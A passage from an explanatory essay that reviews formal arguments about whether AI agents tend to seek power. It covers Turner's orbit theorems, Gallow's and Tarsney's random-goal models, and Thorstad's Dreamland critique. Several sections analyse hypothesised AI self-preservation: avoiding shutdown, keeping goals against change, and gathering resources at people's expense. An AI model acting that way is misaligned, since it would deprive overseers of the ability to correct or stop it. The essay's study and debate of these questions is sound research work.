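The 2021 proofs guarantee only that at least as many versions favor survival as favor shutdown. Turner and colleagues asked whether a million suitable swaps would guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that more swaps do. If each of n swaps turns every version that favors shutdown into one that favors survival, and the resulting versions are all different, then at least n times as many versions favor survival as favor shutdown. Two swaps give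 the two-to-one ratio in the table. Swapping off and kitchen turns the first two rows into the third and fourth, and swapping off and garage turns them into the sixth and fifth.

The average-reward result can depend on surprising details, such as what Pac-Man's game-over screen shows. If it shows the final board, an agent that dies now gets one particular screen, while an agent that survives can still reach thousands of others. If every game ended on the same blank screen, an agent that maximized average reward would have no general tendency to avoid the ghosts, because it would end up staying on that screen forever however well it played. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected that one would not expect a smart agent to behave this way. Turner agreed and suggested studying agents that discount the future very slightly.

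The paper proves less about those agents. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER when γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about optimal actions to future work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) avoids the infinite future by using finite decision trees, in which utility depends only on the final outcome.

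### How this answers the vacuity objection

Shah, who argued that any behavior maximizes some utility function, also co-authored the theorem, and the two claims are compatible. Some reward functions on states favor shutdown, so knowing only that an agent maximizes one of these functions isn't enough to predict what it will do.

The theorem concerns a class of agents whose reward functions can't depend on actions or on the past, which excludes the reward functions Shah built. In the right environments, the functions that favor shutdown can't outnumber those that favor survival. To predict behavior from this, an observer has to assume how likely each function in an orbit is. The natural assumption is that they are all equally likely, as they would be if someone had assigned the rewards without knowing which state was shutdown.

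Real developers know which state is shutdown. Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power-seeking under their conditions. But they note that we do have prior information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also suspect that reward functions without bad incentives may be hard to specify. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that we learn little about an agent from how its swapped versions behave.

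Turner said on the AXRP podcast in 2021 that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's view of real-world risk, and he later judged it more harshly. The paper assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and always acts optimally.

### Gathering resources at other people's expense

Turner and colleagues write that agents that maximize average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment. Thorstad notes that they move from avoiding shutdown to gathering resources without an extended argument. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower others.

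A proof would need to represent the other agents. One agent can also gain power without another losing it. Filan's example is an inventor who builds computers and sells some of them, after which both the inventor and the customers can do more than before.

Turner described preliminary work with Jacob Stavrianos on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. They found that the players' power adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Two bad chess players, for example, each have the power to win, because perfect play would beat the moves the other will actually make. Their power adds up to two wins even though only one can win. As both improve, the surplus shrinks, and more power for one player increasingly means less for the other.

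Turner had no formal result for situations in which everyone could gain. He expected that in a competitive world most of the straightforward ways to gain power would already be taken, so an AI would have to take power from people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem covers an agent that takes resources from a region where people live, but it assumes that those resources are useful for the agent's goal.

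## What decision theory shows about agents with random goals

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that move through a fixed set of states and collect a reward for each one. Two philosophers have instead studied random goals using only expected utility theory. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), finds that an agent with random desires favors certain kinds of choices, but that these don't include most of the items on Bostrom's list. Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that such an agent tends to choose power in several senses, but also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict its choices.

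### Valuing something and pursuing it

Bostrom's statement of the thesis claims that certain things would help agents with a wide range of goals, and that many agents will therefore probably pursue them. Gallow finds the first claim plausible for some of these things but argues that the second doesn't follow from it. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few people try to become billionaires, because trying would take up their time and probably fail. Thorstad draws the same distinction and adds that agents have more than one goal. Someone with many uses for money might still refuse to rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

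One could reply that acquiring resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent than for people. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks will be small is already assuming something about its desires. If an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, any time it spends developing technology is a drawback, however clever the agent is. This answer is weaker for the risk of failure, because greater ability could reduce that risk no matter what the agent wants.

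The first claim also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers accounts based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither supports the worrying conclusion.

### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent would have desires and that, without careful planning by its designers, we should treat them as random. A function D assigns a number to each way the world could turn out, or "world" for short, and a higher number means that the world satisfies the agent's desires better. Gallow calls the desires randomly sampled if our uncertainty about them meets three conditions:

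- The expected value of D is the same number, μ, for every world.
- For each world, D is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow also assumes that each world includes the agent's choice, so two different choices can never lead to the same world. Gallow calls this a "grand world" decision and considers it the realistic case. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might dislike pausing to repurpose humanity's atoms, and we shouldn't rule that out in advance. Under this assumption, any available act is uniquely best for infinitely many possible desires. This is close to Shah's point that every policy maximizes some utility function, so Gallow, like Turner, has to ask how likely the different desires are.

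If we compare only two acts, random desires are equally likely to favor either one. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each symmetric around μ, and the weights add up to zero, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds whatever the acts are and however much the agent knows about their consequences.

With three or more acts, one can be more likely than another to be the best. Suppose an agent can choose world 1, choose world 2, or toss a fair coin that leads to world 3 or world 4. If the value of each world is drawn from the same normal distribution (a bell curve), the agent has about a 35% chance of choosing world 1, a 35% chance of choosing world 2, and a 30% chance of choosing the coin toss. The expected utility of the coin toss is the average of two random numbers. An average tends to lie closer to the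 mean of the distribution than a single number does, so it is less likely to be the highest or the lowest of the three.

This is Gallow's first bias, toward acts that leave less to chance. For each act, Gallow squares the probability of every world it could lead to, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The result is 1 for a certain outcome and about 0.71 for the coin toss. Gallow proves that if desires are normally distributed, an agent is more likely to choose an act the higher this number is. But when there are few acts to choose from, none is very unlikely. Each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

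### Keeping desires and keeping choices

The other two biases appear when an agent makes several decisions in a row. Suppose an agent will soon choose between a and b, and can first change its desires so that it will prefer a. It can end up in one of three worlds: it changes its desires and gets a, it keeps them and gets a, or it keeps them and gets b. If the values of these worlds are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the agent keeps its desires with probability 2/3. This calculation allows for the agent liking or disliking having its desires changed. Gallow expects the same mechanism to operate in many other decisions, but not all.

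A bias toward having more choices later arises in the same way. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of ten days, and each day it can take the prize and end the game or wait for the next one. If the values of the ten resulting worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the first prize has a 1/10 chance of being the best, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 9/10. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should stick to its initial plan or expect its later self to reconsider, but Gallow finds this bias on either view. The bias also appears in Turner's small example if death ends the agent's button presses, even when the histories record every action.

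*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) disputes the case for keeping one's goals, the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow considers most plausible. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the goal by the time the goal goes unachieved. In an example from a discussion of the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. On the paper's view, she wasn't irrational on either day. A critic answers that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and had to press the button to get one.

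Gallow's result supports the critic because the model assumes that the agent uses its present desires to evaluate whole worlds, including what happens after those desires change. An agent that didn't care what happened after it lost a goal would not have this reason to keep it.

### Why Gallow finds no general bias toward survival or resources

An agent that favors having more choices doesn't necessarily favor staying alive. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play, with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin by playing, because the safe option leaves nothing more to decide.

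We can calculate this effect for a short version of the game. If the agent's desires are normally distributed and it can play only once, it plays with a probability of 1/2. If it can play up to twice, the probability that it plays the first time rises to about 64%. The example shows that an act can give an agent more later choices while lowering its chance of survival. It doesn't show that agents with random desires usually risk their lives, because real agents seldom lose all their other choices by declining a dangerous game.

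Gallow sees no reason to think the remaining items on the list generally leave less to chance. An agent that improves its own mind might not know what the improved version will decide, and the results of new technology are hard to predict, so this bias could, if anything, count against both self-improvement and new technology. Keeping a novel and disruptive agent alive might also make the future less predictable than ending its life would.

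Even where a bias exists, it may be small. Gallow counts an act as convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it than an agent picking at random from the available acts would be. By that standard, an act could be convergent and still very improbable. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to say either.

A commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* expected most random agents to begin a long plan by gaining technology and resources that they could use later. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that begin by seeking power, which would make random agents more likely to start that way, but that those plans may also leave more to chance, which would make agents less likely to choose them. Gallow didn't know which effect would be larger.

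The commenter answered that the result about pairs of acts is little help in predicting how a long plan begins. Almost every agent could start by improving its technology even if it was equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. The ten prizes show that the commenter is right. The agent is as likely to prefer taking the first prize to waiting for the seventh as the reverse, but it still waits on the first day nine times out of ten.

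The commenter also suggested a case designed to remove both biases. An agent makes small edits to a list of numbers that describes the world, and it can spend one step on technology that makes each later edit ten times larger. The technology doesn't change how many edits are available, and the agent can predict all the results.

Under Gallow's conditions, with identically distributed values, an agent would then be no more likely to choose the technology than any other first step, because every first step leads to the same number of equally promising worlds. The commenter expected most agents to choose it, but was imagining agents that value similar worlds similarly. Larger edits are useful to such agents because those edits lead to worlds that differ more in value. Gallow defended independent desires as the most natural reading of the claim that a superintelligence could want anything.

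### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. In the model, an agent faces a finite decision tree. Some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function that gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1.

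The utility function is "randomly generated" if it comes from a probability distribution that is:

- **symmetric**, so that swapping which outcome gets which utility never makes a function more or less likely;
- **regular**, so that every region of possible utility functions with more than zero volume has more than zero probability; and
- **almost surely non-uniform**, so that there is zero probability of an agent that values all outcomes equally.

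Symmetry makes all the functions in an orbit equally likely. An observer needs this assumption to turn Turner and colleagues' counts into predictions. The last condition excludes agents that effectively have no goals. Tarsney intends the three conditions to express ignorance about what an agent wants, and adds no others.

A random agent has such a utility function and chooses at random when its best options are tied. A ranking of options is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked option, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

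### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney understands power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and defines four ways in which one option can give an agent more power than another.

| Notion of power | X gives more power than Y if | How often a random agent chooses X |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and at least one more | More often than Y, but not always |
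| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after relabeling the outcomes in Y's lotteries | At least as often as Y |
| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after relabeling the outcomes in Y's lotteries | More often than Y, but not always |

Proposition 1 concerns inclusion, where option X offers everything that option Y does and more. Suppose Y gives the agent an apple, and X lets it choose between an apple and a pear. An agent that prefers apples is indifferent between X and Y, and one that prefers pears chooses X. If no agent likes the two fruits equally, X is chosen three-quarters of the time. In general, X can never be worse than Y, because the agent can still have anything that Y offers. For any lottery that only X offers, some utility function makes it better than everything in Y, and so do all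 sufficiently similar functions. Regularity gives this group of functions a positive probability, so the agent is more likely to choose X than Y.

Interiority means that X extends Y's lotteries in every direction. For example, Y might give each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while X lets the agent raise any one of these probabilities to 0.4 and lower the other two to 0.3. Any agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes can do better with X by making its favorite more likely. Proposition 2 generalizes this. Whatever lottery an agent likes best in Y, X lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney notes that such an agent would no longer be certain to do better with X if agents could have arbitrarily strong aversions to particular actions.

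Both notions require X to offer everything that Y does, which is rare in real decisions. Permuted inclusion is less demanding because it doesn't depend on which outcomes the agent can influence. A random agent is at least as likely to choose X as Y when X includes Y in this permuted sense (Proposition 3). By symmetry, the agent is equally likely to prefer Y's lotteries or a relabeled copy of them, and X contains the copy. Turner and colleagues' argument about copies uses the same idea.

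But even if X gives an agent more power in this sense, the agent isn't necessarily more likely to choose it. In Tarsney's counterexample, Y is a lottery over three outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. X offers a choice between the same lottery with the first two probabilities swapped and a lottery with probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses Y, and an agent with the opposite preference chooses X. The extra lottery in X appeals only to agents that would have chosen X anyway, so an agent is equally likely to choose X or Y.

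According to Proposition 4, permuted interiority removes such ties. Suppose an agent very slightly prefers Y's lotteries to their relabeled copy. If the copy lies in the interior of X's set, X also offers lotteries that the agent likes slightly better than the copy, enough to make it choose X. Such agents have a positive probability, so X is more likely to be chosen than Y. An agent with a strong preference can still choose Y. If Y gives an 80% chance of a certain outcome and X never gives more than 20%, an agent that cares only about that outcome will choose Y, however many other lotteries X offers.

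### Whether power is useful by definition

A similar objection to the vacuity objection applies to the claim that agents want power. If power means the ability to get what one wants, then the claim is trivial, and we can't use it to predict what agents will do. Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

Gallow observes that on some definitions of power, "it becomes tautological that power would be instrumentally valuable to have". If power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, then what makes an agent powerful depends on its ends. An observer who doesn't know those ends can't tell what the agent's power would look like, or whether it would reduce anyone else's. Gallow compares calling this kind of power useful to saying that birthday candles are useful as long as having them has no drawbacks, which is true but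 gives us no reason to expect robots to carry birthday candles.

Other writers define power as having more options. Under this definition, the claim that power is useful is not a tautology, but Gallow doubts that more options are always better. A longer menu takes longer to read, and having more options than other people can cause resentment.

Tarsney's definitions avoid the tautology because they depend on which lotteries an agent can bring about, not on which ones it wants. Tarsney accepts that the first two propositions are mathematically simple but gives two reasons to find them informative. The first is that they help predict when agents will take risks to gain power. Suppose Y is worth 0.5 to an agent and X is worth 0.6, but trying to get X carries a risk of an outcome worth 0. The agent will try if the risk is below 1/6. When X is better in the interiority sense, every agent with random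 goals will accept some risk to get it, though perhaps only a tiny one.

The second reason is that the propositions cover several items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so it has only one lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power in the inclusion sense, and usually more. The same is true of free information, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's lotteries in every direction, but Tarsney acknowledges that this requires considerable idealization.

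The reply answers the charge of tautology, but applying the propositions requires further assumptions about what the agent cares about. If worlds count as different depending on whether the agent was destroyed or chose to do nothing, a surviving agent can't reproduce the lottery it would have had if destroyed. The inclusion argument for survival then fails, which partly explains why Tarsney supports a general tendency to survive and Gallow does not. Choosing between their models again means deciding what utility can depend on.

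### Why no complete ranking of power predicts choice

All four of Tarsney's notions leave many pairs of options unranked. Proposition 5 shows that no measure can score every option so that random agents always tend to choose the option with the higher score.

Suppose there are four outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out one outcome, which leaves each of the others with a probability of 1/3. Option B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves each of the others with 1/6. Which option is better depends on the shape of the agent's utility function.

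| Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| One worth 0, the rest worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One worth 1, the rest worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent of the first kind mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent of the second kind wants to make the one good outcome more likely. A regular distribution can't produce only one of these kinds, but it can come as close to that as we like. Some admissible distributions therefore make a random agent almost certain to choose A, and others make it almost certain to choose B. A complete ranking has to put one option at least as high as the other, so it will be wrong for some of these distributions.

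Tarsney considers a measure that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. A and B both score 31/48, because A's advantage in guaranteeing that one of three outcomes happens cancels out B's advantage in making a single outcome likely. Random agents may still be more likely to choose one option than the other. An agent prefers A exactly when the utilities of its second- and third-best outcomes add up to more than those of its best and worst outcomes, and the three conditions don't determine how often that happens.

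Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that ignores how agents get their goals will either leave some options unranked or fail to predict choices, although this matters less for agents that could gain nearly absolute power. If each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then A and B are equally likely, but this adds an assumption about where the agent's goals come from.

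## Whether the distribution over goals is arbitrary

To predict what an agent with an unknown goal will do, an observer has to decide how likely each goal is. Gallow and Tarsney both treat all possible outcomes alike, and Turner and colleagues have to assume something similar before they can predict anything from their counts. A common objection is that this assumption determines the result in advance, because the probabilities depend on how the modeler divides the world into outcomes.

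### The principle of indifference

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the name "principle of indifference" to the old rule that we should give alternatives equal probabilities if we know of no reason to favor one over another. He warned that it can lead to contradictions. The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, retells Keynes's simplest example, which is about a book we haven't seen. We have no more reason to think its cover is red than to think it isn't, so the probability of red is 1/2. By the same reasoning, black and blue also have a probability of 1/2 each, and the three add up to 3/2.

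One remedy is to divide the possibilities as finely as possible and apply the rule only to that division. For two tossed coins, this gives a probability of 1/4 to each of four results, instead of 1/3 each to no heads, one head and two heads. Norton answers that 1/4 is right because of how people toss coins, not because the division is fine. If the two coins are in a collector's display case, the collector probably wants to show both sides, so one head and one tail is the likeliest arrangement. Colors also have no finest division. We could treat equal ranges of wavelength as equally likely, or equal ranges of frequency, but these choices give different probabilities, because light between 400 and 500 nanometers covers more than twice the frequency range of light between 600 and 700.

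The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* describes a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2 if all lengths are equally likely. It is 1/4 if all face areas are equally likely, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

Goals raise the same difficulty. The robot in the earlier example can switch off, stay in the kitchen or stay in the garage. If it is equally likely to prefer being off or being on, it switches off with probability 1/2. If each of the three states is equally likely to be its favorite, the probability is 1/3. If the modeler distinguishes a hundred ways of being off and again treats each state as equally likely to be the favorite, the probability is 100/102, or about 98%.

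Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make this criticism of the argument that AI systems will probably scheme against people because more possible goals lead to scheming than don't. They also consider the philosopher Michael Huemer's suggestion that we apply indifference only to the variables that explain the others. In the cube factory, that would be the side length if the machines set the length and the area and volume followed from it. An AI's goals would qualify only if they explained its behavior, as they might if the system stored its goal in a separate component and the rest of the system worked toward whatever goal was stored there. Belrose and Pope think talk of goals just summarizes patterns of behavior, so even Huemer's rule would not justify treating all goals as equally likely.

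### What orbits avoid and what they assume

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single distribution over goals by considering a distribution's orbit, which is the set of its relabeled versions. For any distribution, at least as many of these versions favor keeping options open as favor the alternative.

This removes much of the trouble that the cubes illustrate. Suppose one modeler thinks each state's reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and another thinks the same about the square of the reward. Squaring these numbers does not change which is highest, so both modelers conclude that a patient robot switches off with probability 1/3. They could still disagree about gambles, because the choice between two gambles depends on how much better one outcome is than another, so no complete ranking in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* can predict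 every choice.

The orbit argument still depends on how the modeler divides outcomes into states. If the modeler divides "off" into a hundred states, the reward function has more values to rearrange, and most of the rearranged versions favor a state in which the robot is off. The argument also assumes that every rearrangement of a possible goal is itself a possible goal, and using it to make a prediction requires assuming that these rearrangements are equally likely.

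The philosopher Rudolf Carnap relied on a similar symmetry. Suppose we know that exactly two of three objects, a, b and c, are red. Carnap gives the three possible arrangements equal probabilities, because the objects differ only in their names. But for a robot, being off and being in the garage differ in much more than their names, and its designers will usually care which it prefers.

Turner answered the splitting problem in *MDPs are not subjective* by arguing that the agent's inputs and outputs determine which states exist. In a discussion with readers of the same essay, also posted as *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he explained how to make a prediction. We start with the environment, consider the encodings that engineers might give the agent, and for each encoding choose a distribution over the goals we expect people to assign. We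 then use the theory to work out what optimal policies tend to do. Turner argued that nothing subjective remains once we have included all these beliefs. That seems right, but his critics question the beliefs about goals themselves.

Some readers disliked the way *Instrumental Divergence* spreads probability over desires, and Gallow asked them which distribution they would use instead. This is a fair question for anyone who claims that most superintelligent agents would seek power, since "most" has no meaning without some way of weighing the possibilities. But critics such as Belrose and Pope don't make that claim, so they don't need to supply a distribution.

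*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on a distribution over goals. It starts with a goal that requires a system to keep operating for some time, such as watching over a hospital patient until morning. Shutting the system down at midnight would leave the goal less fully achieved, and the paper assumes that the agent counts this as a loss. This argument needs no claim about most goals, but it covers only agents whose goals have this form. Predicting what an unfamiliar system will do still requires knowing how common such goals are.

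### Dreamland

Thorstad uses splitting to construct a counterexample, starting from an eight-state environment in Turner and colleagues' paper. The agent starts in the middle and can shut down permanently or enter a room on the left or right. It can't leave a room after entering. Beyond each entrance are two more states, and the agent can move back and forth between them. In the right room it can also stay in either state, but in the left room it can stay in only one. The options in the right room therefore contain a copy of the options in the left room, which contain a copy of the single option after shutdown. By the theorem, most reward functions favor the right room over the left and either room over shutdown.

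Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can get from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If we assume that the agent can also stay where it is, and if Dreamland is large enough, Dreamland's options contain a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem now implies that most reward functions favor Dreamland. If each state there stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep, most agents would be willing to count sheep forever, even if they could not be persuaded to shut down.

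The tendency can be as strong as we like. Suppose the robot in the hallway can enter a Dreamland of 98 states instead of switching off. Of the 100 places where it could now stay forever, 98 are in Dreamland. If a reward function gives all 100 places different values, a patient robot enters Dreamland under 98% of the function's versions. When there was a single off state instead of Dreamland, the robot switched off under only a third of the versions.

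Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger they describe is easy to remove, because developers could teach their systems about Dreamland. Thorstad calls this a failure of "threat durability". A way for AI to cause a catastrophe is weak evidence of serious risk if people can easily block it.

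Alternatively, defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, value them about equally, and treat the whole network much as it would treat one shutdown state. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response but thinks that it gives up the original argument. The theorem predicts that agents will avoid shutdown because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. If replacing that state with a huge network would barely change what agents do, then the number of states is a poor guide to whether they will avoid shutdown.

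### Replies to the dilemma

The conclusion that most agents would enter Dreamland is easier to accept than Thorstad suggests. Turner had already accepted a similar conclusion about Pac-Man's game-over screens. The theorem compares many goals in one environment, so it can't be used to predict what an agent that already has a goal will do when someone adds new states. A robot that gets a reward of 10 in the garage and nothing in any dream will still go to the garage, however many dreams there are. To make Dreamland attractive, developers would have to train systems that care about the differences between dreams as much as the differences between rooms, and they would have little use for a robot that preferred dreaming to every job they gave it.

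Defenders who say that the dreams are all alike can still count outcomes by the differences that an agent could care about. If plausible goals distinguish the kitchen from the garage but not one dream from another, each room counts as one outcome and so does all of Dreamland, and the robot stays out of Dreamland under two-thirds of the versions.

Thorstad is right that this changes the argument. The structure of the environment no longer determines the count, so a defender needs evidence about what agents care about. That evidence could also show that the tendency doesn't exist. If an agent cares only about whether it is on or off, then being on in the kitchen and being on in the garage count as the same outcome, which leaves one outcome with the agent on and one with it off.

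### Whether an agent could easily have had other values

Thorstad also objects that relabeling an agent's values does not explain how the agent came to have them. Suppose an agent in the eight-state environment assigns the states the values (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1), where the first value is for shutdown. The table shows these values and two of their relabelings.

| Values | Shutdown | Start | Left room | Right room | Best choice for a patient agent |
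|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 3 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the right | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 0, 1, 3 | Enter the right room |
| Shutdown swapped with a state on the left | 2 | 0 | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 1, 1 | Enter the left room |

There are 1,680 ways to arrange these eight numbers, and only 321 of them, about 19%, make shutdown the single best outcome for an agent that cares about its long-run average. The agent in the first row will still shut down, because it acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them.

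Thorstad therefore looks for a reading on which the other versions matter. The most natural is that the agent could easily have had any of them. If so, it was lucky to end up wanting to shut down, and a developer who trained many such agents in slightly different ways should expect many to avoid shutdown.

To show that this doesn't follow, Thorstad imagines having to choose between helping an old lady cross the street and robbing her. Thorstad values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery mildly good and helping terrible. Some people may have had such values, but it isn't plausible that Thorstad could easily have been one of them, even with different parents and a different upbringing. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added as options, the four values can be arranged in 24 ways, 18 of which favor a crime. Each further crime added to the list raises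 that share but barely raises the chance that Thorstad will commit one.

The example shows that the number of versions doesn't establish a probability. It gives less support to the claim that AI systems will be safe. We know enough about people to be confident that most wouldn't rob the old lady. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent agent, even with imperfect training and capacity for moral learning, would reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That prediction about training needs its own evidence. The 2024 paper makes the more limited point that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about the designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

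Readers of the forum essay *counting arguments in ai safety* debated whether counting could be some evidence. One reader argued that friendly AI systems are rare under almost any description of the possible systems, unless the description contains a lot of very specific information. The essay's author answered with an analogy from biology. Only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has made legs common among such animals anyway. Nobody really knows how hard it is to build a training process that does the same for AI systems that don't kill people. The author agreed that counts are some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the further they are from how developers train these systems.

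### Rewards that depend on a few features

Turner, too, came to think that the original theorems counted too many goals. Designers reward agents for things that they can observe, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring touchdowns in football. Most ways of reassigning these rewards among states would give high values to unrelated states that no simple rule could describe. Turner therefore asked what happens if the reward can depend only on a few features of each state.

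In one of Turner's gridworlds, an agent has to go left or right. It can stop on a blank square or a triangle on the left, or on a blank square, a circle or a star on the right. If each of these five places can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees only that at least half of the ways to arrange a given set of rewards favor going right, counting ties as favoring right. The guarantee is no higher because the three places on the right have room for only one separate copy of the two on the left. Turner conjectured a stronger result that would raise the guarantee to 3/5.

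Now suppose only the shapes matter. The reward is α₁ on the triangle, α₂ on the circle, α₃ on the star and 0 on a blank square. The agent can find a blank square on either side, so those squares never give it a reason to prefer one direction. It prefers the left only if the triangle's weight is positive and higher than the other two. With weights of 5, 2 and 1, for example, it goes left. If the triangle's weight is swapped with the circle's or the star's, it goes right. Every version that favors the left therefore produces two that favor the right, and the guaranteed share rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

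Other features weaken the tendency. If an agent's reward depends only on whether it is dead or alive, swapping the two weights turns a preference for life into a preference for death, so the two preferences are equally common. If the reward could instead differ for every state in the same environment, reward functions that favor survival might outnumber those that favor death by a thousand to one.

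The theorem doesn't apply with some features. Suppose the reward is α₁x + α₂y, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Going left takes the agent to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right takes it to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Swapping the two coordinates can't turn the positions on the left into those on the right, because it doesn't change any signs. If both weights are −1, the agent's final reward is 2 on the left and −2 on the right. Swapping these equal weights changes nothing, so every version of this goal favors going left. If the modeler also allowed the weights to change sign, neither direction would have an advantage, because each goal that favored the left would have a counterpart that favored the right. The environment alone doesn't determine which of these changes to allow.

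Turner applied the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II. Suppose a developer trains an agent with a reward that adds up the resources it holds at the end of the game, each multiplied by a weight. If any weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as possible. If all the weights are negative, it learns to get rid of its resources and collect no more. A reader pointed out that an agent that started with a large stockpile might still attack its opponent to stop it from interfering with the disposal. Turner agreed that this would happen in some games, but not in the standard one, where an agent can spend its few starting resources almost at once. A prediction of the agent's behavior therefore depends on both the rules of the game and the weights that developers are likely to choose, which will seldom all be negative.

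### Which relabelings have to be possible

Turner and Tadepalli state the general condition in their theorem about multiple swaps. If only some goals are plausible, each swap must turn every plausible goal that favors being off into a plausible goal that favors staying on. If there are n such swaps and no two of them ever produce the same goal, then at least n times as many plausible goals in each orbit favor staying on as favor being off.

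This condition is weaker than requiring every relabeling to be plausible, because it only restricts what happens to goals that favor being off. But it still excludes many cases. For the robot with rewards of 10, 5 and 0, a developer might consider only the two versions that give 10 for being off. Swapping that reward with the one for the kitchen or the garage then never produces another plausible goal, so the theorem does not apply, and the robot switches off under both versions. Suppose instead that the developer would consider 10 for being off and 5 for the kitchen, or the reverse, but would never reward the garage. Then only the kitchen swap produces a plausible goal, and the theorem guarantees only a tie between goals that favor staying on and goals that favor switching off.

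The condition also explains what goes wrong in the Dreamland example. To show that most agents go to Dreamland, we would have to take a goal that favors the garage and swap the garage with one particular dream. An agent with the new goal would want that dream and be indifferent to the others. If training would never produce such a specific preference, the condition fails, and the 98% includes goals that no agent will have.

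We can extend the argument from counts of plausible goals to probabilities. Suppose each swapped goal is at least c times as likely as the goal it came from. The total probability of goals that favor staying on is then at least n × c times that of goals that favor being off. Consider again the developer who is 90% likely to give being off the highest reward. If the two versions that do so are equally likely, each has a probability of 45%. If the other four versions share the remaining 10% equally, each has a probability of 2.5%, so c is 1/18. With two swaps, n × c is 1/9, so the odds in favor of staying on are only 1 to 9.

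Thorstad's street example has a large n and a tiny c. Splitting an outcome into many raises n, but it lowers c if agents don't care about the differences. Turner thought that the ways people specify objectives are flexible enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations. Thorstad thinks that designers and moral learning make the dangerous swaps much less likely than the goals they start from. This disagreement is about facts, so we could study which rewards developers write and how small changes to them alter behavior. But a trained system need not adopt its reward function as its goal, so an estimate of c must also account for which goals training favors.

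## The retargetability argument for agents that are not optimal

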